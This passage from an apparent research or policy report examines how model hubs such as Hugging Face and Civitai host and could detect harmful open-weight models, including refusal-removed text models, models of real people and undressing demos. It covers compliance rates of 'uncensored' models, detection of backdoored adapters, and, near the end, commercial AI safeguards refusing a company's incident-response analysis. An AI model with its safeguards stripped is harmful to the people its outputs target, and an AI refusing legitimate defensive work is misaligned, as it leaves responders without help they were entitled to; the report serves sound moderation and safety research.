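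Foreign hubs also copy models, often to enlarge their own catalogues. On one of the hubs that Wang and colleagues studied, 93% of the harmful models came from Civitai. If Civitai deletes the original, the copy is still subject to another company's rules, and perhaps another country's laws. Those rules can be stricter, and four developers had filled their models' descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, apparently hoping that automated moderation on other hubs would block unauthorised copies.

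### A formula for displacement

A simple formula shows how far displacement can undo a removal. Suppose a provider serves a share s of all use of a harmful service and cuts off all its users. A share r of those users resume elsewhere, at i times their old rate.

If total use before the removal is 1, the use that never depended on this provider is 1 − s, and it continues. Users who resume elsewhere add s × r × i. Total use afterwards is 1 − s + sri, so it has fallen by:

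**s(1 − ri)**

If s = 0.8, r = 0.5 and i = 1.2, which are assumed values rather than measurements, then ri = 0.6 and total use falls by 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, or 32%. A provider with four-fifths of the market has removed only about a third of total use, even though half of its users gave up. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

| Assumed case | s | r | i | Change in total use |
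|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −32% |
| Few users resume elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −61% |
| Nearly all resume elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | +6% |
| The provider is small | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −8% |
| Half the provider's users already have their own copies | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −16% |

Total use rises after a removal if the share of users who resume elsewhere, multiplied by their activity relative to before, is greater than 1. If those who resume are 20% more active than before, total use rises when more than 83% of users resume. For Parler, the product was probably close to 1, since its users' visits to other fringe networks roughly replaced their visits to Parler.

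The last row matters most for open-weight models. People keep the copies they have downloaded, so s should include only use that the hub can still interrupt. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identifies more than 34,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority of them on Civitai. But nobody knows how much of the use of these models came from people who had already saved a copy, a problem that does not arise with hosted inference.

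The formula also treats all users as equally active, which can be badly wrong. The Kiwi Farms members who kept posting after the disruption were 16% of everyone who had ever posted, but they had written about half of all the posts, so r should be weighted by how much people use a service. The same is probably true of fake sexual images. The most prolific person on the 4chan board produced 780 images and videos, so a removal that stopped hundreds of occasional users could matter less than whether that one person continued.

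Publicity can also bring in new users, as it did at Kiwi Farms. The formula leaves them out, so their use would have to be subtracted from the fall in use.

### Nobody seems to have measured the harm

No published study appears to compare harm to people before and after a hub removed a model. The studies of Civitai, Hugging Face and the archives measure whether files are available. Cui and colleagues counted 24,105 abusive images and videos, but they began eight months after Civitai's ban and have no earlier figures from the same board.

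Their data suggest that deleting models of named people may do little to protect victims who are not celebrities, such as a classmate or an ex-partner. Nearly all the sexual models of specific people that users shared on the board depicted female celebrities, yet about 56% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities. People who make these images no longer need a special model for each victim, because current tools can work from a single photograph.

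Researchers could test the effect on public figures with the method Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used for Parler. They could compare the number of new fake images before and after May 2025 for celebrities whose models Civitai deleted and for similar celebrities who never had a model there. Wagner and Cetinic's list would identify the first group. No such list exists for private victims, so researchers would have to rely on police reports and helpline calls, which can also rise because publicity has made more victims willing to come forward.

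## Counts and audits of what model hubs host

*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face in a crawl on 28 February 2026. A repository is an online folder that holds a model's files and usually a description. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the nonprofit AI Forensics, reported that in July the hub hosted more than 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are demos that people can use in a browser.

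Hugging Face had thus gained at least 1,500 models a day since the crawl, too many for anyone to examine by hand. Most researchers who count harmful models instead search for telltale words, sort the results with an AI classifier and test a few models at most, so their totals depend heavily on the words they choose.

### A few thousand models account for half of all downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* has the best record of downloads, based on Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of its nine authors worked at the company. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which made up more than half of the hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of downloads. They also listed the 200 most downloaded models of each week. Because many models reappeared, the list had only 2,875 models, which accounted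 for 49.6% of all downloads.

A hub could therefore cover half of its downloads by examining a few thousand models. That would work better for some harms than for others. Those models might well include a popular one that writes malware, but they would not include a model of a classmate's face, because someone needs to download it only once to make fake nudes.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the totals, especially for small models. One widely used program for running models downloads the same small, old model whenever its developers test their code. But a company can also download a large model once and serve thousands of customers from its own copy. *The ATOM Report* still finds that Hugging Face's download figures correlate strongly with other available usage data. The download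 figures are good enough to show which models are popular, but not how many people use them.

### Between 3,000 and 12,000 refusal-removed models

Four counts of refusal-removed text models on Hugging Face differ by a factor of more than three.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched repository names, tags and descriptions for words that suggest someone has weakened a model's safeguards. After excluding models such as image generators, he was left with 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. His keywords included "roleplay", which many people use for ordinary games and fiction, and he did not check each model for altered refusals.

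For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as false matches. Of the remaining 12,360 repositories, 3,471 were original releases of models with refusals removed, and 8,164 were repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on home computers. The rest were 547 merged models and 178 datasets. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown.

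| Count | Period | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Text models that match a keyword, including repackaged copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs, everything | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, repackaged copies, merged models and datasets, after sorting by AI | 12,360 |
| 10a Labs, originals only | January 2024 to March 2026 | Models whose safeguards the uploader had removed | 3,471 |
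| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, which an AI system identified from a small set of examples | 11,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags for removed safeguards | More than 6,500 |

Most of the disagreement comes from copies. More than half of the repositories Sokhansanj counted were in a format used mainly to run models on home computers, so his total is closer to 10a Labs' full count than to its count of originals. The figure of 11,000, which 10a Labs cites from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), uses a broader definition that covers any model lacking proper content filtering and ethical safeguards, including models trained on toxic material to make them better at producing it.

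Stokel-Walker's figure is the most recent but well below 10a Labs' total. He does not explain who counted the models or how. The most likely reason for the gap is that he reports only tagged models, whereas 10a Labs also searched names and descriptions and included datasets, so his lower number is not evidence that Hugging Face had been deleting such models. According to 10a Labs, uploaders published about 89 original models a month until a tool that automates the process came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

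All four counts depend partly on what uploaders disclose. Night Heron, the fictional crime writer's model with "uncensored" in its description, would probably appear in every one. If its maker had called it "Heron for novelists" and written nothing else, a keyword search would miss it.

Even the highest count is less than 0.5% of the models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads for the models in his set, although about a tenth of them had no download figures. One popular unmodified model alone had 38.4 million. Both totals come from the hub's public figures, which can include repeated downloads by the same person.

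### A few accounts supply most of the copies

In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts accounted for 60.6% of downloads and 20 accounts for 85.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the 60.6% to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, but the detailed results show that it is the share of the top five. 10a Labs found that three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, and that 61% of the people who removed refusals from models published just one such model.

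10a Labs concludes that deleting originals does little, because each has 2.4 copies on average. That average is misleading because one uploader's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. The other originals averaged fewer than two, and some may have had none. All the counted copies were also on Hugging Face, so the company could delete them along with the originals if it could recognise them.

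The large repackagers seem a better target for enforcement than the many people who each upload one model, although some repackagers mostly convert ordinary models. Refusal-removed models were only 6% of the output of one of the top three accounts, so closing that account would have taken more than 20,000 unrelated models offline. Another of the three, which chose models by looking for words such as "uncensored", disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs did not measure how many of that account's 936 copies remained available elsewhere.

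Models with their refusals removed are also available outside Hugging Face. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such a model. The instructions for 43% of these applications mentioned a separate registry that supplies models to a program for running them at home, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

### Labels predict behaviour better for text than for images

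An uploader can call a model "uncensored" without having changed much. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 harmful requests, on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. 10a Labs gives 74.1% for the modified models, citing an earlier preprint of the same study.

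GPT-5 judged the answers. Sokhansanj checked 300 of its judgments against his own, and in 99.7% of cases they agreed on whether the model had complied. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. He selected recent and large models from different families that appeared to have been altered, so the result does not show that 80% compliance is typical of all 8,608. The roleplay models may behave differently. One unmodified model complied with 39% of requests, and the others with 18% or fewer.

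Labels made less difference in a test of image models. Wang and colleagues, whose study of eight hubs is cited in the previous section, tested 170 models that uploaders had advertised for purposes that hubs restrict, along with 18 of the general-purpose models they were based on. An AI judge rated the images from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on requests that matched their advertised purpose, or 3.49 when the researchers added the trigger words that uploaders recommended. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07 across all the requests.

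The original image models could thus already produce much of the same material, so deleting a derivative may achieve little while the original stays online, as with GLM-5.3. But this result is an average over many subjects, and models of real people are probably an exception. A general-purpose model has been trained on many pictures of a film star, but it cannot produce a likeness of a private individual without a photograph or further training.

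### Harmful image models and models of real people

Wang and colleagues searched the eight hubs with 99 keywords and used GPT-5 to classify the results from their titles, tags, descriptions and sample pictures. This produced their total of 23,947 harmful models. When two experts classified a random sample of 500 models, GPT-5's labels matched theirs 90% of the time.

They counted a model as "harmful" if its purpose broke a rule at any of seven hubs. The largest category, sexualised poses and props, covers 17,499 models, and neither Civitai nor Hugging Face restricts it. More than a third of the 23,947 models counted involved copyright or other intellectual property. The total is therefore much larger than the number of models that a hub had failed to remove under its own rules. Only 935 were models of real people.

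*Deepfakes on Demand* has a far higher figure for models of real people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected every Civitai model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439 at the end of December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads. Not all of them showed celebrities, and one depicted an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

The difference is mainly due to timing. Hawkins and his colleagues collected their data five months before Civitai banned models of real people, and Wang and colleagues finished a year after the ban. Timing also helps to explain why researchers later put the number of models Civitai deleted at 50,000 or more. In December 2024, users were adding nearly 2,400 models tagged "Celebrity" a month. At that rate, the total would have passed 46,000 by the ban, not counting models without the tag.

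Hawkins and his colleagues also compared Civitai with Hugging Face. They searched both hubs for models from two popular families of image generators, left out those that hardly anyone downloaded, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. Real people were depicted by 1,884 of the 10,191 models on Civitai (18%), compared with 197 of the 5,158 on Hugging Face (4%). Across both hubs, 96% of the models that depicted real people depicted women.

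A category's share of uploads can differ considerably from its share of downloads. On Hugging Face, models with openly sexual names made up 4% of the sample but 10% of its monthly downloads. On Civitai, models of real people made up 18% of the sample and 12% of its downloads. The two hubs' download totals are not directly comparable because Civitai publishes lifetime figures and Hugging Face provided only monthly ones.

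Hugging Face's low share reflects the period before Civitai's ban. After the ban, 404 Media found, users copied thousands of models to Hugging Face under generic names. Keyword searches miss such models. Wang and colleagues found only 621 harmful models when they searched Hugging Face directly, but the archive they studied linked to 3,820 model files stored there. Of the repositories that held those files, 62% had no description and another 18% had a blank one. Moderators who rely on user reports also miss these models, because a person browsing the hub sees nothing to report.

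Hawkins and his colleagues think all these models probably broke Hugging Face's rules, although the rules do not explicitly forbid models of a person's likeness. They cite the 2023 policy's clause against content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", and they found no sign of consent on any of the model pages they examined. Wang and colleagues also class Hugging Face as a hub that restricts such models.

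### What people build with the models

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and his colleagues generated no images, so they could not tell how many of the models work well or what people make with them. Someone who downloads a model could use it to produce thousands of abusive pictures or never use it at all.

Public software gives a little more information about how people use the models. 10a Labs used an AI classifier to sort the 1,643 GitHub applications in its study and reports that 25% were explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The other 75% could be used for good or harm. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used harmful image models, but judged that only 15 of them, about 1%, were designed for harmful services.

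The two teams searched for different things. 10a Labs searched partly for suspicious kinds of application, then discarded everything that was not an application. Wang and colleagues searched for the models' file names, so they also picked up tutorials, research code and general image software. Two experts then sorted the projects by hand. Neither figure measures the share of users who cause harm, because people who run a model privately have no reason to publish a project on GitHub, and a published project may have no users.

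### The audit of Hugging Face's browser demos

Using a Space takes less skill than running a downloaded model. A visitor opens a page, uploads a photograph, types a request and gets a new picture, usually without paying. Bouchaud and Semenzin ran a simple search for demos marked "not safe for work" and found live tools for undressing people in photographs. They also found posts in which users compared undressing services on price and on how well the fakes preserved the victim's face.

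For the three-part audit, Bouchaud collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks on 25 June 2026. He then had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video to look for any moderation the developer had included. Only 3% showed evidence of checking the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph. The report omits the number of Spaces reviewed and the language model's error rate. Reading the code would also miss refusals trained into the model and filters run by outside services.

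Bouchaud then tested whether the models themselves would refuse. He took the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant, gave each an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for a topless version. He used one plainly worded request and did not try to get around safeguards. Seven complied. Nine models are too few for a reliable percentage, but they powered some of the most prominent demos on the site.

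These two results show what people could do with the demos. To find out what people actually ask for, Bouchaud set up decoy image-editing Spaces that looked like ordinary tools and did not advertise sexual content. When a visitor submitted a picture and a request, the Space recorded the request and returned a generic error message without generating anything.

In one week, the decoys received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% of them as sexual. The rest were routine jobs such as removing a background. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor, and fulfilling them would have produced child sexual abuse material.

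### How far to trust the 73%

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound for such Spaces because they did not present theirs as sexual, but the true share could be lower. Many well-known tools remove backgrounds, but few will undress somebody, so people who want fake nudes may be more likely to try unfamiliar demos. Visitors also received an error every time. Someone with a routine job could easily go elsewhere, while someone with fewer options might reword the request and try again. Removing exact duplicates would leave those reworded requests in the count.

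The researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they cannot tell how many people made the 1,081 submissions. The percentages cover only requests to a few decoys in one week, so they don't measure how Hugging Face's users behave in general.

The classification adds more uncertainty because Bouchaud and Semenzin do not report how accurate it was. They used AI partly to spare their staff from looking at the material, and checked a subset by hand. Errors would matter most in the figure for minors, since age is difficult to judge from a picture and, with only about 53 cases, a dozen mistakes would change the figure noticeably. A large error in the 73% is less likely because most sexual requests are easy to recognise. Some visitors may also have uploaded AI-generated pictures, so it is unclear how many showed real people.

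Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person, whereas most of the popular models in *Deepfakes on Demand* depicted actresses, musicians and other well-known women. The difference comes from the technology, as with the 4chan images that Cui and colleagues studied. People train models mostly of celebrities, but an editing tool works on any photograph.

Decoys raise their own ethical problems. Neither the visitors nor the people in their photographs knew they were part of a study. Bouchaud and Semenzin answer that they generated no images, did nothing to encourage misuse and told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no right to use. They also informed Hugging Face of the findings before publication and included some of its feedback. The weakest point is the handling of the photographs, some of which apparently showed children. The report explains how little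 other data the team collected, but not how it stored or deleted the pictures. This evidence would have been hard to get less intrusively, since no public record of users' requests existed and people rarely admit to such requests in surveys.

### A hub could filter the demos it runs

Hugging Face has to decide whether to offer the whole model if it only stores the file, but it can block individual requests if it runs the model in a Space on its own machines. For example, it can allow background removal and block fake nudes, even if both requests go to the same model. Blocking individual requests makes it easier to protect victims without taking tools away from everyone else.

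Relying on uploaders to add filters has not worked well. Among the harmful models that Wang and colleagues identified, 1,141 were full models rather than adapters. Only 45 of these came with the standard safety filter, and eight of those 45 included instructions for turning it off. If the hub ran a filter separately, uploaders could not disable it.

A filter cannot determine whether the person in a photograph has consented, but it could apply a narrow rule, such as blocking requests to turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude one. Thirty of the face-swapping apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested already refuse such requests. The rule would still allow other AI-generated pornography, which Bouchaud and Semenzin do not oppose in itself, but it would prevent some adults from editing pictures of themselves in this way.

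Adding moderation to every Space would be harder than adding it to a single app, because each Space is a separate program written by its uploader, and some may send the processing to another company's servers. Hugging Face could instead make moderation a condition for hosting image-editing demos, or test the demos itself. AI Forensics built a prototype for such tests in August 2026, according to its project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Checking every photograph would also increase surveillance of people who are only restoring family pictures, although the pictures already pass through the hub's machines.

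If a filter blocked them, some users would run the model at home, and others could pay another host. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one model with its refusals removed among the 529 on a major service that connects users to hosted text models. Hosts of image models were far less selective. Wang and colleagues found that two providers offered 3,930 of the harmful models in their study, almost all of them from one provider. Those companies also run the models for users, so they could apply the same filter. An EU ban on undressing tools, due to take effect on 2 December 2026, gives them a reason to do so.

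## Tests of whether a provider can recognise a harmful model

A hub that only stores a model's files has no requests to filter, so it has to judge the model itself. Hugging Face hosts nearly 3 million models, so software has to do the first screening. The software can search the uploader's description, compare the file with known files, check the weights for signs of which model it was derived from or what data it was trained on, or run the model and grade its outputs.

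### Names and model cards

A model card is the page where an uploader describes a model. Searching cards for telltale words takes almost no work per model and finds uploaders who advertise a model's harmful uses. It also produces false matches, as 10a Labs found, and misses uploaders who give their models generic names, as the people who copied Civitai's banned models did.

Adapter files often contain information saved by the training software. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, examined this information for 63,288 image adapters from one large hub. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) One training program, used for 21% of the adapters, saves a detailed record that includes the captions and any trigger words, which are terms a user types to activate what the adapter has learned. Another, used for 45%, records little more than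 which base model was used, how long training lasted and one trigger word.

Uploaders control all these records, so anyone who wants to hide a model's purpose can leave them blank or falsify them. Labels are unreliable even for legal adult content. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that many adapters labelled safe for work specialise in sexual images.

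### File hashes

A hub can calculate a hash of each new file and compare it with the hashes of files it has banned. Hashing takes one pass through the file, and two different files practically never share a hash. A match is therefore enough to justify automatic deletion, provided the original ban was right.

However, a hash gives no information about a new model. Any change to the weights also produces a different hash, as Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces*. A hub would therefore need a separate hash for each of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, even though they behave much like the originals.

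### Lineage tests

Lineage tests look for a family resemblance that survives such changes. Thakur and Khoury's test needs only the weights of two models. Each model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds a correction to the data passing through it. Multiplying a block's weight matrices together gives a single matrix, M, that roughly describes the correction. Training pushes M towards a multiple of the identity matrix in every model, related or not, so Thakur and Khoury subtract that part:

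**R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I**

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal, d is the width of M, and I is the identity matrix. The remainder, R, differs between independently trained models, but fine-tuning leaves it largely unchanged. The lineage score is the similarity between the two models' remainders in each block, averaged across blocks. It is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The test classifies two models as related if their score is higher than the first model's score with every model in a set known to be unrelated to it.

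In a trial on 45 pairs of small language models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one, even after fine-tuning or compression. The test also correctly distinguished three descendants of Meta's Llama 2 from seven unrelated models with the same architecture. On the small models, it ran 76 times faster than the closest alternative that could also withstand attempts to disguise the weights.

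These are small trials, and a hub would need a very low rate of false matches. With n unrelated models for comparison, all independent of one another, the method guarantees a false-match rate of at most 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take 99 independently trained models of the same architecture, and few architectures are likely to have so many. The test also cannot compare models of different shapes. If someone trains a new model from scratch to imitate a harmful one, the test treats it as unrelated because it inherits no weights.

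Investigators who cannot see a model's weights can compare its outputs with those of other models. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that models are most likely to produce. For all five models tested that were fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, the method placed the true base model among its top two candidates. But two models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, above the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from a shared base, so a high score may reflect shared data instead of shared ancestry. The margin is also small for heavily compressed models, which scored 0.82 to 0.85 against their originals, while the highest score between two different models was 0.81.

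Neither method shows which of two related models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to infer the order from the probabilities that models assign to given answers, since a child model should inherit its parent's improvement on the parent's training data. A hub could often determine the order more simply from the upload dates.

A lineage test could link the fictional Night Heron to Heron even if the hobbyist had left the model card blank, and the hub would then know that Heron's licence applied. But the test would also link a version adapted for medical notes to Heron, so the hub would still have to find out whether either derivative was harmful.

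### Inspecting the training data

Training data is better evidence of what a model is for. If the data is public, a hub can compare it with known illegal images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that an open dataset used to train popular image models contained hundreds of known abuse images. New images are harder to find. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) shows that current detectors cannot even remove every picture of a child from a dataset.

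People who upload derivative models often don't disclose their training data, so researchers try to infer it from the model. When they check for child sexual abuse material, they must do this without generating images, because even a failed attempt to generate such material is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States.

In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, Budd, Joshi and colleagues (February 2026) propose combining several methods that meet this condition: analysing how the model represents concepts, classifying the path it takes from random noise towards a picture, inspecting its parameters, and encoding the model with a neural network. They call the framework promising but leave controlled experiments to future work, so its error rate is not yet known. ESGI's brief for the project, which has the same title, restricted experiments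 to harmless concepts such as food, vehicles and animals.

Suriyakumar and colleagues have tested a method called Gaussian probing on adapters that people made to generate abuse material. Authorised organisations kept the adapters, and the researchers never handled abuse images. The method loads an adapter with its base model, feeds in random noise and records the activity in the model's inner layers, stopping before it produces a picture. A classifier then learns which patterns of activity go with which kind of adapter.

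The method recognised all the abuse adapters for three base models, but there were only 18, 34 and 74 of them. A method that misses 15% of such adapters would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching all 18. The method also flagged up to about 4% of the other adapters, depending on the base model and type of content. Some of these flags may be correct, because some of the flagged adult-content adapters may have been trained on abuse images.

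For two of the base models, the researchers ran 512 noise samples per adapter through 30 steps each, which takes about as much computation as generating 512 pictures. For the largest model, they used only four samples because of computing and security constraints.

Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, avoid running the model at all. An adapter is a set of changes to the base model's weight matrices. In a simplified case, each change has the form:

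**ΔW = γ × w × aᵀ**

The vector a represents the cue that activates the adapter, w represents what the adapter adds to the model's output, and γ is the strength of the change. The test extracts the direction of w, which stays the same if someone changes the trigger word or the strength. An ordinary processor can extract this direction from the adapter file.

The researchers could not lawfully train abuse adapters, so they trained adapters on synthetic faces of adults, youths and children. Given one adapter from an age group and one from outside it, their classifier ranked the right one higher 99.3% of the time on average. It still recognised child faces well when the adapter produced them only in response to a secret trigger. On 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, it made no confident false identifications. That result is still compatible with a true error rate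 of about 0.5%, which would mean about 300 false flags among the 63,288 adapters in their survey.

A classifier for age is not enough to detect abuse, because an illustrator of children's books might train an innocent adapter on pictures of children. Africa and colleagues had no adapters that combined children with sexual content, and they needed a separate classifier for each base model. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the test and withheld the details.

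Some tests rely on traits that harmful models happen to share rather than on what the models do. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that makers of adult-content adapters on Civitai tended to train them more heavily, which left larger changes in the weights. A simple classifier relied on this difference. When the researchers removed the difference without changing what the adapters did, the classifier became much less accurate, but Gaussian probing did not. A test that works on today's uploads may therefore stop working once uploaders know about it.

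Similar methods exist for text models. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a secret trigger. The detector reduces each LoRA adapter to 20 numbers, and it correctly classified every test adapter across three model families. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with its base and finds that the strongest differences correspond closely to newly learned behaviour. A hub could use such a comparison to choose which models to test further.

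### Running the model

Giving a model test prompts is the most direct way to learn what it will do. Sokhansanj, for example, used 50 harmful requests per model. Doing the same for 3 million models would require generating and grading 150 million answers. The largest models also need several expensive processors to run. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) calls this kind of testing "expensive, slow, gameable, and invasive".

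Choosing a pass mark is also hard. Even the unmodified models in Sokhansanj's test complied with some harmful requests, so a strict one would fail some ordinary models from large developers. A model with a backdoor can also pass if none of the test prompts contains its trigger.

*What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes difficulties particular to testing image models. A tester may not know which words produce the forbidden subject, and finding a prompt that works can take hundreds of attempts per model. Software trained on photographs also often fails to recognise the subject in a generated picture.

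Yuan and colleagues instead compare the inner workings of a fine-tuned model with those of its base during the late stages of generating a picture, when the prompt matters less. On 690 models that users had shared on Civitai, their method detected particular celebrities or characters with more than 90% accuracy and was 18 to 40 times faster than generating pictures. But it needs example pictures of its target, so a hub could use it to search for a list of film stars, but not for a classmate whose name and pictures it doesn't have. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that using example pictures of abuse material would be illegal.

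### The AI Forensics prototype for Spaces

Testing is easier when the forbidden behaviour is specific and the model already runs on the hub. After its July 2026 audit of Hugging Face's browser demos, AI Forensics built a system to find Spaces that can undress people. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain how it works. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.)

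The system submits a picture to a Space and runs two freely available programs on the result. One checks whether the face still belongs to the same person, and the other looks for nudity or other sexual content. Both conditions matter because a nude picture of an invented person does not count as non-consensual intimate imagery.

Bouchaud and Faddoul argue that Hugging Face could moderate Spaces automatically, despite objections that each one runs its uploader's own code. They report that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs operate an app. In August the prototype found several Spaces that could undress people in photos.

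Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates, so the prototype shows that automatic testing is possible but not how well it would work across the site. The result depends on an arbitrary threshold for how similar two faces must be. A nudity detector can also miss sexualised pictures of clothed people, which some visitors to the audit's decoy Spaces requested. The system cannot detect a Space that makes fake nudes of celebrities from their names alone, because there is no original face to compare with the output. This limitation may matter less because few of the requests in the audit concerned public figures.

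A developer could also show testers a harmless version, as the network of disguised phone apps did, or change the Space after it passes. Hugging Face would therefore have to repeat the test, preferably from accounts that look like ordinary users'. It has an advantage over an app store here because it hosts the Space's code and can see when an uploader changes it.

### Why malware is easier to find

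Hugging Face already scans every upload for malware. It uses ClamAV, a general virus scanner, and services from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). It also checks pickle files, which can run code as soon as someone opens them, for suspicious components.

A malware scanner looks for instructions that would harm the computer that runs them. Those instructions have to be in the model file or the code that comes with it, and there is little reason for a harmless model to contain, for example, a command that sends passwords to a stranger. The weights of a harmful language model contain no such instructions. The same weights can produce a murder scene for a novelist and a threat to an ex-partner, and whether they cause harm depends on what the user asks and does with the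 answer.

People who download models usually welcome a warning about a virus, but those who download a refusal-removed model often want what the hub is trying to detect, and may help others find it again.

Even malware scanning is imperfect. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run an attacker's code, some of them in a loading option called "safe mode". *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found about 45,000 repositories on five hubs with custom code of the kind that can run when a user loads the model. It concludes that there are too many uploads for people to review and that automatic scanning is not enough either.

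### A good test can still produce mostly false flags

Suppose 9,000 of a hub's 3 million models break a rule, and a test catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test would correctly flag 8,550 models and miss 450. It would also wrongly flag 29,910 of the other 2,991,000, so only about 22% of the 38,460 flagged models would break the rule.

In general, if a share p of models break the rule, and the test catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of flags that are right is:

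**pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)**

When violations are rare, the result depends heavily on f. The table changes one assumption at a time. In its last row, the hub tests only 30,000 models that users have reported or a keyword search has found, and 6,000 of them break the rule.

| Assumed case | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8,550 | 29,910 | 22% |
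| False-flag rate of 4% | 8,550 | 119,640 | 7% |
| False-flag rate of 0.1% | 8,550 | 2,991 | 74% |
| Only 30,000 suspicious models tested | 5,700 | 240 | 96% |

Automatic deletion in the starting case would remove about 3.5 harmless models for every harmful one. Nearly 30,000 uploads would be wrongly deleted, and their owners would need a way to appeal. At a false-flag rate of 4%, near the worst that Suriyakumar and colleagues measured, automatic deletion would remove 14 harmless models for every harmful one.

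Human review looks more practical. If each check takes ten minutes, reviewing the 38,460 flagged models would take about 6,400 hours, or a year's work for four people. After that, the reviewers would only need to check new uploads that the test flagged. At 1,500 uploads a day, that would be about 19 models, or roughly three hours' work. The total would grow if the hub ran a separate test for each of its rules, but a company the size of Hugging Face could probably afford to pay the reviewers.

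Finding evidence for the reviewers to examine is harder. They can read a model's card, see what else its uploader has published and, for text models, try some prompts. But they cannot lawfully check an adapter suspected of producing abuse images by generating one. They would need help from an organisation authorised to handle such material, or a second test, which would help only if its errors differed from those of the first.

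Flags are much more reliable when a hub tests only suspicious models, but this misses the 3,000 harmful models that nobody had reported or labelled, which are the ones their uploaders took the most care to hide. A hub could act quickly on suspicious models and use broad scans only to decide which others to review.

### When safeguards blocked the defenders

A filter can correctly recognise attack-related content but misjudge the person sending it, as happened after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team had to use the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

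The attackers' log of more than 17,000 events was full of real attack commands and exploit code, so the filters had correctly recognised dangerous material. But they could not identify the people sending it as the victims, and Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

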